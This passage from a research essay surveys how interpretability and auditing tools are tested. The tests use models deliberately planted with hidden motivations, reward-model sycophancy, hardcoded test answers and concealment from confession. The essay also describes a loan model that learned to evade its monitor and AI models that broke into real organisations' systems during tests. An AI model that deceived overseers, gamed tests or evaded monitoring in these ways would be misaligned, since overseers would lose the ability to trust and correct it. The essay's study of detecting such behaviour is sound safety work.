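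In text completion, the target continues raw text instead of answering a user. In prefilling, the agent chooses the first words of the target's response. The three best tools all use a second model to write many varied prompts and collect the responses. When the agent had to write the prompts itself, the same techniques gave 34.5% to 35.0%, no better than conversation alone.

Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap: a tool can produce good evidence without making the agent more successful. Sometimes the agent does not use the tool, as in two thirds of the runs that offered text completion. In other runs the tool distracts the agent. Agents that read the Petri summaries sent the target about a third as many test messages as agents that did not, and half of the agents with summaries used their messages on hypotheses taken from Petri, such as self-preservation. The agent can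 also fail to draw the right conclusion. When one target hardcoded the answers to programming tests, an SAE feature concerned the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the hardcoding.

A tool with a lower average success rate can still find things that other tools miss. The agent identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 runs with Petri, compared with 17 without it. When the model withheld information to protect animals, the agent identified this in 37 runs with Petri, compared with 60 without it. An auditor could therefore benefit from running separate investigations with and without the tool.

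Tools that read activations helped in some cases. On one model that was sceptical of AI regulation, adding SAE features raised the number of successes from 1 to 8 out of 16. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and prefilling with many prompts raised it to 15. However, this model was one of twelve used to develop the tools, so they may do worse on a new target.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with models trained on documents and on evasive answers, but on only 22.2% with models trained on example conversations and penalised for confessing. On this second group, nine of the twelve added tools did worse than conversation alone, and none did better by more than 2.1 percentage points. Text completion reached 86.6% on the first group, probably in part because continuing raw text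 resembles the way those models learned their behaviour.

### Auditors with natural language autoencoders

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in words, would help an agent find the hidden motivation in the same model. In earlier work, success had depended on tools that led auditors to the training data. This time the researchers also tested agents that could not search that data, and they trained both the NLA and the SAE they compared it with only on general text. Anthropic reports that agents without access to the data succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with the NLA and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools.

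In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate in it, and read NLA explanations that described this as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had features for individual preferences, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected them. The NLA mainly helped the agents identify the common cause, and did not help them find significantly more of the individual preferences.

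At these rates, an agent needs seven or eight attempts per win with the NLA and more than 33 without it. The NLA is therefore cheaper per win if an attempt with it costs less than about four times as much as one without it, excluding the considerable cost of training the NLA. The trial also had a grader who knew the answer. If attempts are independent, ten of them at a 12% success rate give a 72% chance of at least one win, but a real auditor would have ten reports and no grader to pick out the correct one.

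Two choices may have made the task easier than a real audit. The researchers trained the NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific preferences but not reward models. An auditor facing an unknown model would not know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, because the old rules had undervalued it. They checked the new grader against 22 reports that two researchers had graded by hand, then kept it fixed for all runs.

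It is also uncertain how much of the answer came from the activations. The NLA's two parts started as copies of the target, so they inherited its knowledge of the fictional study. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that training the NLA drew out this knowledge. For an auditor, this is still a success, because the knowledge was in the target. To test whether the answer came from the activations, researchers could apply the same NLA to activations from the original model and count how often its output still mentions reward models.

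When agents could search the text containing the invented documents, the NLA did not help them. They often searched for "reward model" and found the fictional study almost at once. Agents that could search all the training data did worse, because they looked mainly in the later stages of training, where they expected to find the cause.

### Are planted properties easier to find?

The main objection to all these tests is that a planted property may be easier to find than a natural one. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by training the model further on a narrow set of examples, and Minder and colleagues found in 2025 that this changes a small, readable part of the model's representations. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a behaviour may be spread more widely if it develops gradually during ordinary training.

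A method's failure on planted models is a reason to investigate it further, but not always a reason to discard it. *InterpBench* presents its small planted networks as an easy test that can still rule methods out, because a method that fails on them will not be reliable on the largest models. But plain attribution patching failed on these networks, perhaps only because their gradients were unusually small, and it did well on the ordinary models in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark.

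Planting a property can also make it harder to find. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, examined small models with a hidden rule for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car. The training that planted the rule had also taught some of them to answer with a single word. When asked to explain a decision, one such model gave no reasons, so an auditor could learn nothing by asking. The researchers retrained 80 models with the same rules using direct preference optimisation, which learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The retrained models were better at general conversation and wrote more like the original model.

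They then tried nine interpretability tools on both versions. One was the logit lens, which reads an activation as a list of likely words. For this tool, differences in how well the models had kept their general abilities and natural style explained an additional quarter of the variation in how much retraining helped. In a separate collection of 19 models, the logit lens also worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge (correlation 0.76). These results are only correlations, but they are evidence against assuming that a planted model is always an easier target.

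Wang and colleagues recommend checking planted models for such damage before using them to compare tools. They also reduce the damage by averaging each trained model's weights with those of the original, which weakens the planted behaviour but preserves more of the model's other behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues plant the same behaviour in several ways, since nobody knows which method produces models most like a future model whose problem was not planted. A tool that succeeds on only one kind of planted model may depend on how the researchers planted the behaviour.

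### Why natural cases lack an answer key

Testing on natural cases would avoid these problems if researchers could label the cases. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers usually can't do this for deception. The dangerous kind is strategic deception, in which a model acts to give somebody a false belief, and a transcript is rarely enough to establish the model's motive.

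One of their examples is a model trained to assess loan applications. Its training rewarded it for disfavouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality. The model learned to describe those applicants in more critical language, which the monitor didn't penalise. It may have planned to fool the monitor, or it may have just learned to write critically about some nationalities. A detector of strategic deception should respond only if the model planned to fool the monitor, and the researchers don't know whether it did.

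The labels are also ambiguous in two other ways. Many experiments put a model in a fictional scenario that encourages deception, and the model may be playing a role without trying to mislead anyone. A prompt can also change what the model treats as true, so a statement that contradicts what the model said elsewhere may be honest in that context.

Researchers can plant a behaviour in a model, for example by training it to give wrong answers to users called Alice. They will know exactly what triggers the behaviour, but not whether the model is trying to make Alice believe anything. Without knowing that, they can't check whether a deception detector is right about the model. Smith and colleagues suggest investigating this by varying the situation, for example by changing what the model has reason to think its audience believes. If the model adapts its behaviour to the change, a simple reflex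 becomes a less likely explanation.

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Researchers could look for statements that a model believes to be false, whatever its motive, but they would still have to establish what it believes. They could take labels from the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, which Smith and colleagues think is sound for current models but may not be for future ones. They could also collect cases from ordinary use. Smith and colleagues expect each of these approaches to help, but none to be enough alone.

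Researchers sometimes later find the answer to a problem that nobody planted, as when Anthropic's researchers found faulty training examples that could explain Claude's unexpected answers in Russian. A benchmark made of such cases would not need planted problems, but it would contain only solved problems, which may be easier than unsolved ones.

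## When can a proof or a calibrated estimate replace a heuristic?

Researchers need labelled cases to measure how often a deception detector is wrong. If they can define a property mathematically, they may be able to prove it from the network's weights without labels. The proof has to specify a property of the output and the set of inputs for which it holds.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) describes the usual procedure for verifying a neural network. A researcher gives a program called a verifier the network, the permitted inputs and a description of unsafe outputs. The verifier returns "yes" if no permitted input can produce an unsafe output, and "no" otherwise.

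Researchers have studied one property more than any other, robustness to small changes in an image. A network is certifiably robust around an image $x$ if no change within a radius $\epsilon$ alters its label:

$$\text{label}(x') = \text{label}(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x' - x\| \le \epsilon$$

An attacker who fails to find an adversarial example has tried only some of these altered images, but a certificate covers all of them.

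Verifiers can settle the question exactly for many networks, but this is slow, so they often calculate bounds on the output, and the bounds can be too loose. Suppose a pixel's brightness lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and two neurons both copy it. The network answers "cat" if three times the first neuron, minus twice the second, minus 0.1, is positive. Both neurons hold the same number, so the score is the brightness minus 0.1. That is at least 0.3, and the label never changes. A verifier that bounds each neuron separately must allow for the first being 0.4 while the second is 0.6:

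$$3 \times 0.4 - 2 \times 0.6 - 0.1 = -0.1$$

It therefore can't certify the label, although the label is stable.

Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verification is still limited for state-of-the-art models, and their own experiments used small image classifiers for tasks such as recognising handwritten digits. A robustness certificate is also local, covering only images close to the chosen one. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) wanted a guarantee about a model's performance over all its inputs.

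### Proving how accurate a small model is

Gross and colleagues trained small transformers to read four numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. There are about 16.8 million such sequences, few enough to test them all. They trained 151 models from different random starting points, and the average accuracy was 99.92%.

They then worked out how the models do it. Each model's single attention head reads mainly from the largest number and copies it to the output. When a number increases by one, the attention it receives grows by a factor of about 3.4.

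Each of their proofs shows that a model's accuracy is at least some number $b$. A program calculates $b$ from the weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program's result can never exceed the true accuracy of any model of this kind. If the researchers have misunderstood a model, they get a low value of $b$, but never a false one. They measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. The table gives averages over the 151 models:

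| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Try every sequence | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only simplified sequences | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also bound parts of the model separately | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without the averaging trick | 34.9% | 2 million |

The 34-million-operation proof uses simplified sequences that contain at most three different numbers. For example, 10, 30, 50, 20 has simplified versions such as 10, 10, 50, 20 and 30, 30, 50, 20, which keep the largest number, 50, and the last number, 20, where the model gives its answer. Gross and colleagues prove that if the model is right on every simplified version, it is also right on the original. The number of cases then grows with 64<sup>3</sup> instead of 64<sup>4</sup>. The guarantee is weaker because the proof counts a sequence as wrong whenever the model fails on one of its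 simplified versions, even if the model gets the original right.

The shorter proofs also use the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number. Gross and colleagues split the table of attention scores into simple patterns. The strongest, which tracks size, was about 620 times as strong as the next, so they can calculate with that one pattern and bound the rest.

Bounding the parts of a score separately causes the same problem as in the example of two neurons that copy one pixel, and the averaging trick reduces it. Suppose one part of a score is 10*y* and another is 1 − 10*y*, give or take 0.5, where *y* is either 0 or 1. The true minimum of the sum is 0.5. Minimising each part separately gives 0 and −9.5, for a bound of −9.5, because the two minimums use different values of *y*. If researchers first move the average of the second part, 1 − 10*y*, into the first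 part, the first part is always 1 and the second is at least −0.5, so the bound equals the true minimum of 0.5. On the real models, this trick doubled the guaranteed accuracy with about the same amount of computation.

The interpretation that guided these proofs came from ordinary, fallible methods. Gross and colleagues examined one model's matrices, formed a hypothesis about what the head does, and confirmed it with summary statistics from the other models. They used the hypothesis to decide which cases to merge and which terms to approximate. The bound holds even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the proof accounts for any error these choices introduced.

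A good explanation should give a tight bound from a short proof, so a tight bound is also evidence that the interpretation is good. For one type of short proof, bounds were tighter for models in which the size pattern was more dominant, and this dominance explained 41% of the variation. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to grade any explanation of a model's mechanism, and cites further papers from 2024 and 2025 that use the approach.

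Testing a few thousand random sequences is an easier way to estimate accuracy, and would show with high confidence that it is above 99%, which is higher than any of the short proofs can guarantee. On a task this small, the proofs are more useful as a test of understanding.

### Errors that nobody can explain

When researchers test a circuit by patching, they replace the parts outside it with values from another prompt, whereas in a compact proof they have to assume that the unexplained parts take the worst possible values. Suppose a calculation contains 100 errors, each either +1 or −1. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 10 in size, but a proof without any information about the signs has to allow for a total of 100.

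This problem gets worse when matrices are multiplied together. The table of attention scores is a product of several matrices, and approximating the whole table by its strongest pattern leaves only a small error. When Gross and colleagues approximated each matrix separately and allowed for the worst combination of errors, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, and the accuracy guarantee became worthless. They could avoid this by multiplying the matrices out, but they were approximating to save that computation.

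They suspect that such errors often don't build up for reasons that have no short explanation. If so, the problem will probably get worse in deeper networks, which have more places for errors to combine. Their models had one layer and lacked the blocks of neurons that make up much of an ordinary transformer.

### Checking an interpretation step by step

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) sets conditions that an interpretation should meet and uses sampling to test whether it does. It treats the interpretation as a second, human-readable program whose steps match the network's. For each step, the researchers supply one translation from activations to symbols and another back.

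Researchers can test a single step by running the network up to that step, translating its activations into symbols, applying the interpretation's version of the step, and comparing the result with what the network computes. They can also run the interpretation from the beginning and compare it with the network at the same point. Both tests have a second version, in which the researchers translate the interpretation's result back into activations, run the rest of the network, and check whether its final answer changes. These four tests are the axioms, and each requires agreement on at least a share $1-\varepsilon$ of inputs from a stated distribution.

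Testing each step of an interpretation separately is not enough to show that the whole interpretation matches the network. If each of 20 steps agrees with the network on 99% of inputs, the errors may fall on different inputs, so the tests guarantee only 80% agreement overall, and with 100 steps they guarantee nothing. Palumbo and colleagues point out that a well-known interpretation of a network for modular addition (adding numbers and keeping the remainder) came with evidence for individual steps but not for the steps in sequence.

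They applied the axioms to that network and to a new one, which decides with 99.76% accuracy whether a logical formula with ten clauses and up to five true-or-false variables can be satisfied. They interpret the new network's first layer as identifying the clauses and its second as trying out assignments of true and false to the variables (there are at most 32 possible assignments). They report that both networks' interpretations satisfy the axioms. Their evidence is a confidence interval from test inputs, which statistically bounds how often an interpretation disagrees with its network but doesn't rule out disagreement on particular inputs.

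### Circuits with a guarantee

Hadad and colleagues prove that a circuit agrees with the full network over whole regions of inputs. Their simple search starts with the full network and tries removing one component at a time, leaving it out if the remaining circuit still gives nearly the same output. This is usually checked by trying some inputs, but Hadad and colleagues place the circuit and the full network side by side, feed both the same input, and use a verifier to check whether their outputs can differ by more than a set tolerance anywhere in the region.

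They compared the two checks on four sets of images, with 100 circuits for each. The third column gives the share of circuits from the sampled check that stayed within the tolerance throughout the region around their inputs. For the verified check, this share was always 100%.

| Images | Size, sampled / verified | Robust, sampled | Time, sampled / verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects | 16.5 / 19.2 | 46.5% | 0.23 s / 2,971 s |
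| Handwritten digits | 12.6 / 15.8 | 19.2% | 0.31 s / 612 s |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 / 29.6 | 27.6% | 0.11 s / 991 s |
| Aircraft taxiing | 5.8 / 6.8 | 9.5% | 0.01 s / 180 s |

The verified circuits were only slightly larger, so most of the sampled circuits were missing a few necessary components. But verification took thousands of times as long, and the networks had few enough components to test each one.

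Hadad and colleagues can sometimes also prove that no smaller circuit would work. They look for blocking sets, which are groups of components from which every working circuit must include at least one. If two blocking sets have no components in common, every working circuit has at least two components. In some runs, the circuit from the simple search had exactly the minimum number of components proved this way.

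Even then, the certificate doesn't show which circuit the network relies on, because several circuits can reproduce the network's output on every input. This happens in one of Hadad and colleagues' toy examples, as with the two components that copy the same input.

Some researchers use "certified" for evidence weaker than a proof. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026), in *ApproxBrain*, search for small groups of neurons that can still produce walking in a simulated fly. They certify a group of 148 neurons on 32 new simulator settings, with no failures. By the formula for runs with no failures, this rules out failure rates above about 9%, with 95% confidence. They call the smallest groups from their search "best-found" because a heuristic search can't show that no smaller group would work.

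### Heuristic arguments: assuming independence until someone shows otherwise

Gross and colleagues suggest that typical-case arguments might replace worst-case ones where errors compound. The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, has been developing such arguments as a way to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification. Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, set out the basic idea. If we know how likely two events are, and know nothing about how they are related, we multiply:

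$$P(A \text{ and } B) \approx P(A)\,P(B)$$

Suppose a model fails only when two internal features are active together. One is active on 1 in 1,000 prompts and the other on 1 in 2,000, so multiplying the rates gives a first estimate of 1 failure in 2 million prompts. Then somebody notices that both features are active only on medical questions, which make up 1% of prompts. Among medical questions, the features are active 10% and 5% of the time. Multiplying within that group gives 0.5%, and 0.5% of 1% is 1 in 20,000, which is 100 times the first estimate. The estimate may change again if the features turn out to be related among medical questions too.

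This makes the argument defeasible, meaning new information can overturn it. Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Near 10,000, about one number in 9.2 is prime. If *x* and *x* + 2 are independent, both are prime about once in 85 numbers, so there should be about 1.2 such pairs between 10,000 and 10,100. There are four, which chance could explain. The same argument predicts just as many pairs of the form *x* and *x* + 1, but there are none, because one of the two numbers is always even.

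A valid correction can also make an estimate worse. If *x* is an odd prime, *x* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime. Someone who notices only this will double the estimate. But accounting for divisibility by 3, 5 and larger primes mostly lowers it, and all the known corrections together raise the original estimate by only about 30%, so the original was closer than the doubled one.

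Christiano and colleagues want an algorithm that takes a claim and a set of heuristic arguments about it and returns a best guess. It would always return a number and revise it as arguments came in, whereas a proof checker can't verify a claim until someone supplies a complete proof. They list six properties the algorithm should have, such as that its estimate of a sum should equal the sum of its estimates of the terms, but they knew of no algorithm with all six.

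"Heuristic" means different things in "search heuristic" and "heuristic argument". A search heuristic ranks places to look, and its ranking can be good even if its scores are numerically wrong, as is often the case with attribution patching. A heuristic argument estimates a quantity, such as a failure rate, without necessarily leading to an example of the failure. An error in that estimate matters even if it would not change any ranking.

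### Probabilities too small to sample

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested whether such estimates can work when sampling fails. They estimated how often transformers with one, two and four layers would output a particular token when given random input. The true probabilities, which they measured with 4.3 billion samples, were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would usually have found nothing.

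Two of their methods search for inputs that produce the output and then correct for oversampling those inputs. Another, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the presumption of independence: it splits each recorded activation into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts from different inputs. Suppose the model produces the output when the two parts add up to more than 10. In 1,000 samples, the first part reaches 6 only once, the second part reaches 5 only once, on a different input, and no other pairing adds up to more than 10. No sample produces the output, but one of the million possible pairings would, so the estimate is 1 in a million.

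The methods that search for inputs did best, followed by recombination, and both beat plain sampling. Wu and Hilton remain interested in recombination because a search fails if nobody can find an input that works. For example, nobody knows a practical way to find an input that makes SHA-256, a standard hash function, produce a chosen 256-bit output, but if we treat the output bits as random, each output has a probability of 2<sup>−256</sup>. A neural network could contain a failure that is just as hard to trigger on purpose.

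*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* identifies a weakness in the recombination method, which assumes that uncorrelated parts are independent. Suppose *a* is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and *b* is the square of *a*. The two are uncorrelated, but *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 never occur together. Recombination would give that pair a probability of 2/9. In the paper's experiments, the assumption led mainly to overestimates of rare events' probabilities.

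The paper's own method works in stages. It finds activations that come part of the way towards the output, generates new ones like them, and repeats. If one in ten gets through each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. This was more accurate than recombination in the one-layer and four-layer models and about equal in the two-layer model, when the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike. When underestimates cost much more, recombination could win because it tends to guess high. Wu and Hilton's main score has this asymmetry. For a true probability $p$ and an estimate $q$ it is

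$$\frac{p}{q} - \ln\frac{p}{q} - 1$$

An estimate ten times too low scores 6.7 and one ten times too high scores 1.4, where lower is better. A safety auditor may well want underestimates penalized more, but it means the best method depends on how much each kind of error matters.

Wu and Hilton's results also depend on calibration. Their score is undefined for an estimate of zero, so they adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. An auditor would not know these probabilities, because the purpose of the audit is to find them. Researchers can calibrate a method on events common enough to measure, but they then have to assume it remains accurate for much rarer ones.

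### Estimates without any samples

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) from its weights, without running it on any inputs. An MLP is a simple network in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next.

This is possible for a single neuron, for example. Suppose it adds 0.6 times one input and 0.8 times another, then replaces negative results with zero. If the inputs are independent and follow the standard bell curve, so does their weighted sum, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. The neuron's average output is then exactly $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about 0.399. Estimating this average by sampling would take about 3,400 runs to get a typical error of 0.01.

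In later layers the inputs are neither independent nor exactly bell-shaped, so Wu and colleagues also track how pairs and larger groups of neurons vary together, up to a chosen group size, and ignore larger groups. They prove that for networks of a fixed depth with random weights, this needs less computation than sampling once the layers are wide enough. In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best versions had mean squared errors roughly 10 to 100 times smaller than sampling's for the same number of operations. With eight hidden layers, the versions that tracked the largest groups did worse than sampling.

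The method was particularly good at rare events. Wu and colleagues gave it about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples would take. For events with a probability of around 1 in 570,000, which that many samples would almost certainly miss, its typical error was under 30%. They measure computation in arithmetic operations rather than time, and their current program spends most of its time on steps that involve few of those operations.

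All of this applies to networks with random weights. Training gives weights a structure that the method ignores, and Wu and colleagues expect that estimates for trained networks will need information about how training produced that structure. They conjecture that, with such information, calculation can match or beat sampling for any network. They call this bold because it implies that someone could estimate how often one chess program beats another without running any games.

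### Properties without a definition

Proofs and heuristic estimates cover only what somebody has formalised. "The largest of four numbers" has an exact meaning, but strategic deception lacks one because it depends on what a model believes and intends. Nobody can write down a formula for the distribution of real conversations either.

Wu and Hilton reply that formal definitions can cover more than they seem to. One could define buggy code as code for which GPT-4 ends its response with "YES" when asked whether the code contains bugs, and define the input distribution as the output of another model. These definitions are precise, but they make the problem larger, because a certificate would have to cover the models used in the definitions as well. It would also certify only GPT-4's answers, so if GPT-4 never recognises a certain kind of bug, a proof that it almost never answers "YES" would not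 limit how often that bug occurs.

Another reply is to define the harm that deception could lead to, instead of deception itself. A deceptive model might behave well in every test and cause a catastrophe only in real use. Wu and Hilton suggest estimating how often the model would cause a catastrophe on inputs drawn from a distribution broad enough to give every possible input at least a tiny probability. "Catastrophe" would need a definition strict enough that the model could not cause one by accident. The estimates would also have to be extremely accurate. If they could be off by 1 in a million, they could not distinguish a safe model from one that causes a catastrophe on 1 in a billion of these inputs.

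*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* discusses the hope that a full explanation of a deceptive model's behaviour would reveal the deception, since deception is by definition intentional. But in *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) expects that such an explanation could be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would have to read it, and would need some criterion for recognising deception. ARC hopes that for some purposes an algorithm could instead flag cases where a model's behaviour has a different explanation from usual. This needs no definition of deception, but could raise false alarms whenever a model does something harmless in an unusual way.

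For now, the easiest outputs to define are also the ones that least need a proof. Wu and Hilton concede that a developer worried about a particular one-word output could block it with a filter. They are more concerned about behaviour that unfolds over long responses or through actions in the outside world, such as making and carrying out a plan, but their experiments do not cover it.

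## How should a finding be reported so that a pointer is not taken for a proof?

Few findings about AI models come with a proof, so what readers take from a finding depends heavily on its wording. A modest result can become a strong claim without new evidence. A writer may repeat a number without the comparison that gave it meaning, say that a model uses information when a probe has shown only that the model holds it, or report that a property is absent when a search has only failed to find it.

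### How a suggestion hardens into a claim

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, published an estimate that roughly 90% of the units he examined in the neurons of one language model have one main job. He called the audits behind it preliminary. Some readers took the result to mean that interpretability was "all but solved". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *I Can See Everything*, considers the work a real advance but objects that the apparent jump from an earlier 1.7% to 90% is not a fair comparison. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* allows that Cammarata may be right about his result but wrong about what it means.

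A finding that a model holds some information is just as easily mistaken for proof that the model uses it. In Mounk's interview *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks*, the interpretability researcher David Bau asks separately what information a model contains and what the model uses it for. BERT's internal states, for example, held information about phrase boundaries, but removing it hardly changed the model's predictions.

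Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. IST's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* reports that interpretability tools found features related to concealment and strategic manipulation while the model was breaking rules. The newsletter Transformer went further with its headline, *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules*. That may be true, but active features do not establish it, because a feature labelled "concealment" could also respond to any text about hiding things. To support the headline, researchers would need to check whether the feature stays inactive on harmless text of that kind, and whether inhibiting it changes what the model does.

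Anthropic's search for hacking incidents shows that a search can miss what is there. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, because a misconfigured test environment had given them internet access. Forkast reports that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 runs and identified three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that this search, which relied on AI agents, had missed a set of transcripts with internet access. Researchers scanned those in August and found a fourth incident, so the July figure was correct as the number of incidents found but not as the total.

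Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses, and flagged 9.2 million of them (about 2%) for Claude to review. This search found the same four incidents and, in Anthropic's words, "no other cases of similar or worse severity".

That wording is accurate, and the evidence would not support a much stronger claim. Finding four out of four known incidents is a small test, since a search that catches only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time. The researchers also knew what these four looked like before they began. They could read a random sample of the 472 million transcripts that the first scan did not flag, but even if they read 3,000 and found no incidents, the unflagged transcripts could still contain up to about 472,000.

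Anthropic already knew about all four incidents when it began its larger scan, but *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (Stan, 2026) reports that finding them required that scan. This makes the search look more powerful than it was, because recovering known cases is easier than discovering new ones.

### Saying what was estimated

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, want researchers to state a claim's estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity they are trying to measure. The intervention class is the set of changes to the model that they allow. The equivalence class is the set of explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence.

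They use refusal, a model's declining of harmful requests, to show how far different kinds of evidence go:

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts refusal from a layer's activations | Refusal can be read from that layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Changing the activations changes how often the model refuses | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the only mechanism, or the change will work against new jailbreaks |
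| On one jailbroken prompt, a particular change would have restored refusal | The change would have worked on that prompt | It would work on other prompts |

The evidence in the last row supports a counterfactual claim, one about what would have happened in a particular case. Joshi and colleagues describe such claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This seems too pessimistic for the simplest cases, because researchers can rerun a model on the same prompt with one activation changed. It is much harder to show that the changed activation stands for the concept they have in mind.

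What researchers can distinguish depends on what they can vary. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, which look and weigh the same until somebody brings a magnet near them. Similarly, if sentiment and topic always vary together in a dataset, the equivalence class contains both explanations, and a careful report would name both.

Stating the estimand takes one sentence, far less work than answering a causal question, which requires researchers to run interventions and often to have people label the results. Stating it would help most where a probe is accurate but changing the model along the probe's direction does not reliably change its behaviour, a pattern that Joshi and colleagues mention. If a report gave its estimand as "how well this layer predicts refusal", readers would not expect control over refusal. The list of rival explanations is less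 dependable, since researchers can list only the ones they have thought of.

### Disclosing the assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, focus on how researchers reason from an experiment to a cause. They would require a paper to state in its abstract whether it makes a causal claim, and to name the strategy meant to identify the cause. The paper should also list its assumptions, test at least one, and explain how its conclusions would change if the assumptions failed.

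Researchers validate a circuit by showing that it reproduces the model's output, but several circuits may do that. This problem has been summarised as "Validation is not identification". Activation patching also relies on assumptions, including that the patched components account for every causal pathway and that patching does not activate a normally dormant pathway.

Lin and Liu discuss a well-known 2023 circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2, whose discoverers did not state these assumptions when they published it. Makelov and colleagues later showed that patching part of an activation can switch on a dormant pathway. Lin and Liu also cite a 2025 finding that about a third of the features in a larger sparse autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption that either autoencoder had recovered the model's own basic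 units.

Disclosing the assumptions would have shown readers what to test, although it would not have revealed either problem. It takes a paragraph and one additional experiment. Lin and Liu offer templates that researchers can copy into their papers, which makes disclosure easier but could also lead to lists of assumptions that nobody has thought about. They take the idea from econometrics, the statistical study of economic data, where papers routinely state such assumptions. Economists still disagree about causes, but this practice gives them specific assumptions to debate.

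Lin and Liu's own audit shows how easily a claim can go beyond its evidence. A single coder examined ten papers and found that six partly discussed the identification assumptions and none had a dedicated section on them. Two coders then rated 30 papers, and Lin and Liu report the result in one figure as "0/30 papers contain a dedicated identification-assumptions section". But the coders received only each paper's title, abstract, venue, year and type of method, so they could not have seen such a section in the body of a paper. Lin and Liu disclose this limitation, so a careful reader can narrow the claim to titles and abstracts.

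The two coders also agreed on only 57% of papers when they rated how fully each disclosed its assumptions. Lin and Liu say this strengthens their case, since clear disclosures would be easy to recognise. But their case would also have been strengthened if the coders had agreed that the papers disclosed nothing, so the disagreement is weak evidence.

### Making predictions that can fail

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) requires a claim about a model's internals to be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive before it is used to evaluate the model. "This feature is related to desperation" is hard to refute, but an experiment could refute the claim that "Inhibiting this feature will halve the rate of blackmail on 100 new prompts, and inhibiting a random feature will not."

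Their main example is a translation model that has to choose a gender for "the doctor" in Spanish. Suppose that every doctor in its training data is male and every male is a doctor. Researchers find a neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form. The neuron may respond to doctors, in which case the model infers gender from a profession. Or it may respond to males, in which case the neuron is no evidence of bias. The training data cannot settle this, but new cases can:

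| Person in the sentence | If the neuron responds to doctors | If it responds to males |
|---|---|---|
| Male doctor | Active | Active |
| Female doctor | Active | Inactive |
| Male nurse | Inactive | Active |

Reporting only the first interpretation would attribute to the model a bias it might not have. The test requires finding or writing suitable examples, which may be difficult because they are the kind the training data lacks.

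Lee and colleagues recount a problem from 2024, when researchers identified a feature for refusal using text in a chat format, but it did not carry over when the model processed ordinary web text. Testing a prediction of this kind, that the feature would work in both settings, would have revealed the failure before anyone relied on the feature.

Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods and find that none meets all three standards. Attention maps, which show the positions a model reads from, fail all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility, while probes pass on it and get "maybe" on the other two. These ratings are judgements, not measurements, and a single rating can hide an important difference. For example, the hallucination probe's predictions carried over to new questions, but its choice of neurons did not.

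### Separating exploration from confirmation

A prediction is a weak test if researchers choose it after seeing the answer. They can avoid this by exploring one part of their data, writing down the hypothesis and the test, and then running the test once on data they have not examined. The written protocol should specify the prompts, layers, measure of success and comparison. If researchers could reasonably choose among 20 independent versions of an analysis, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, there is a 64% chance that at least one version will produce a false positive.

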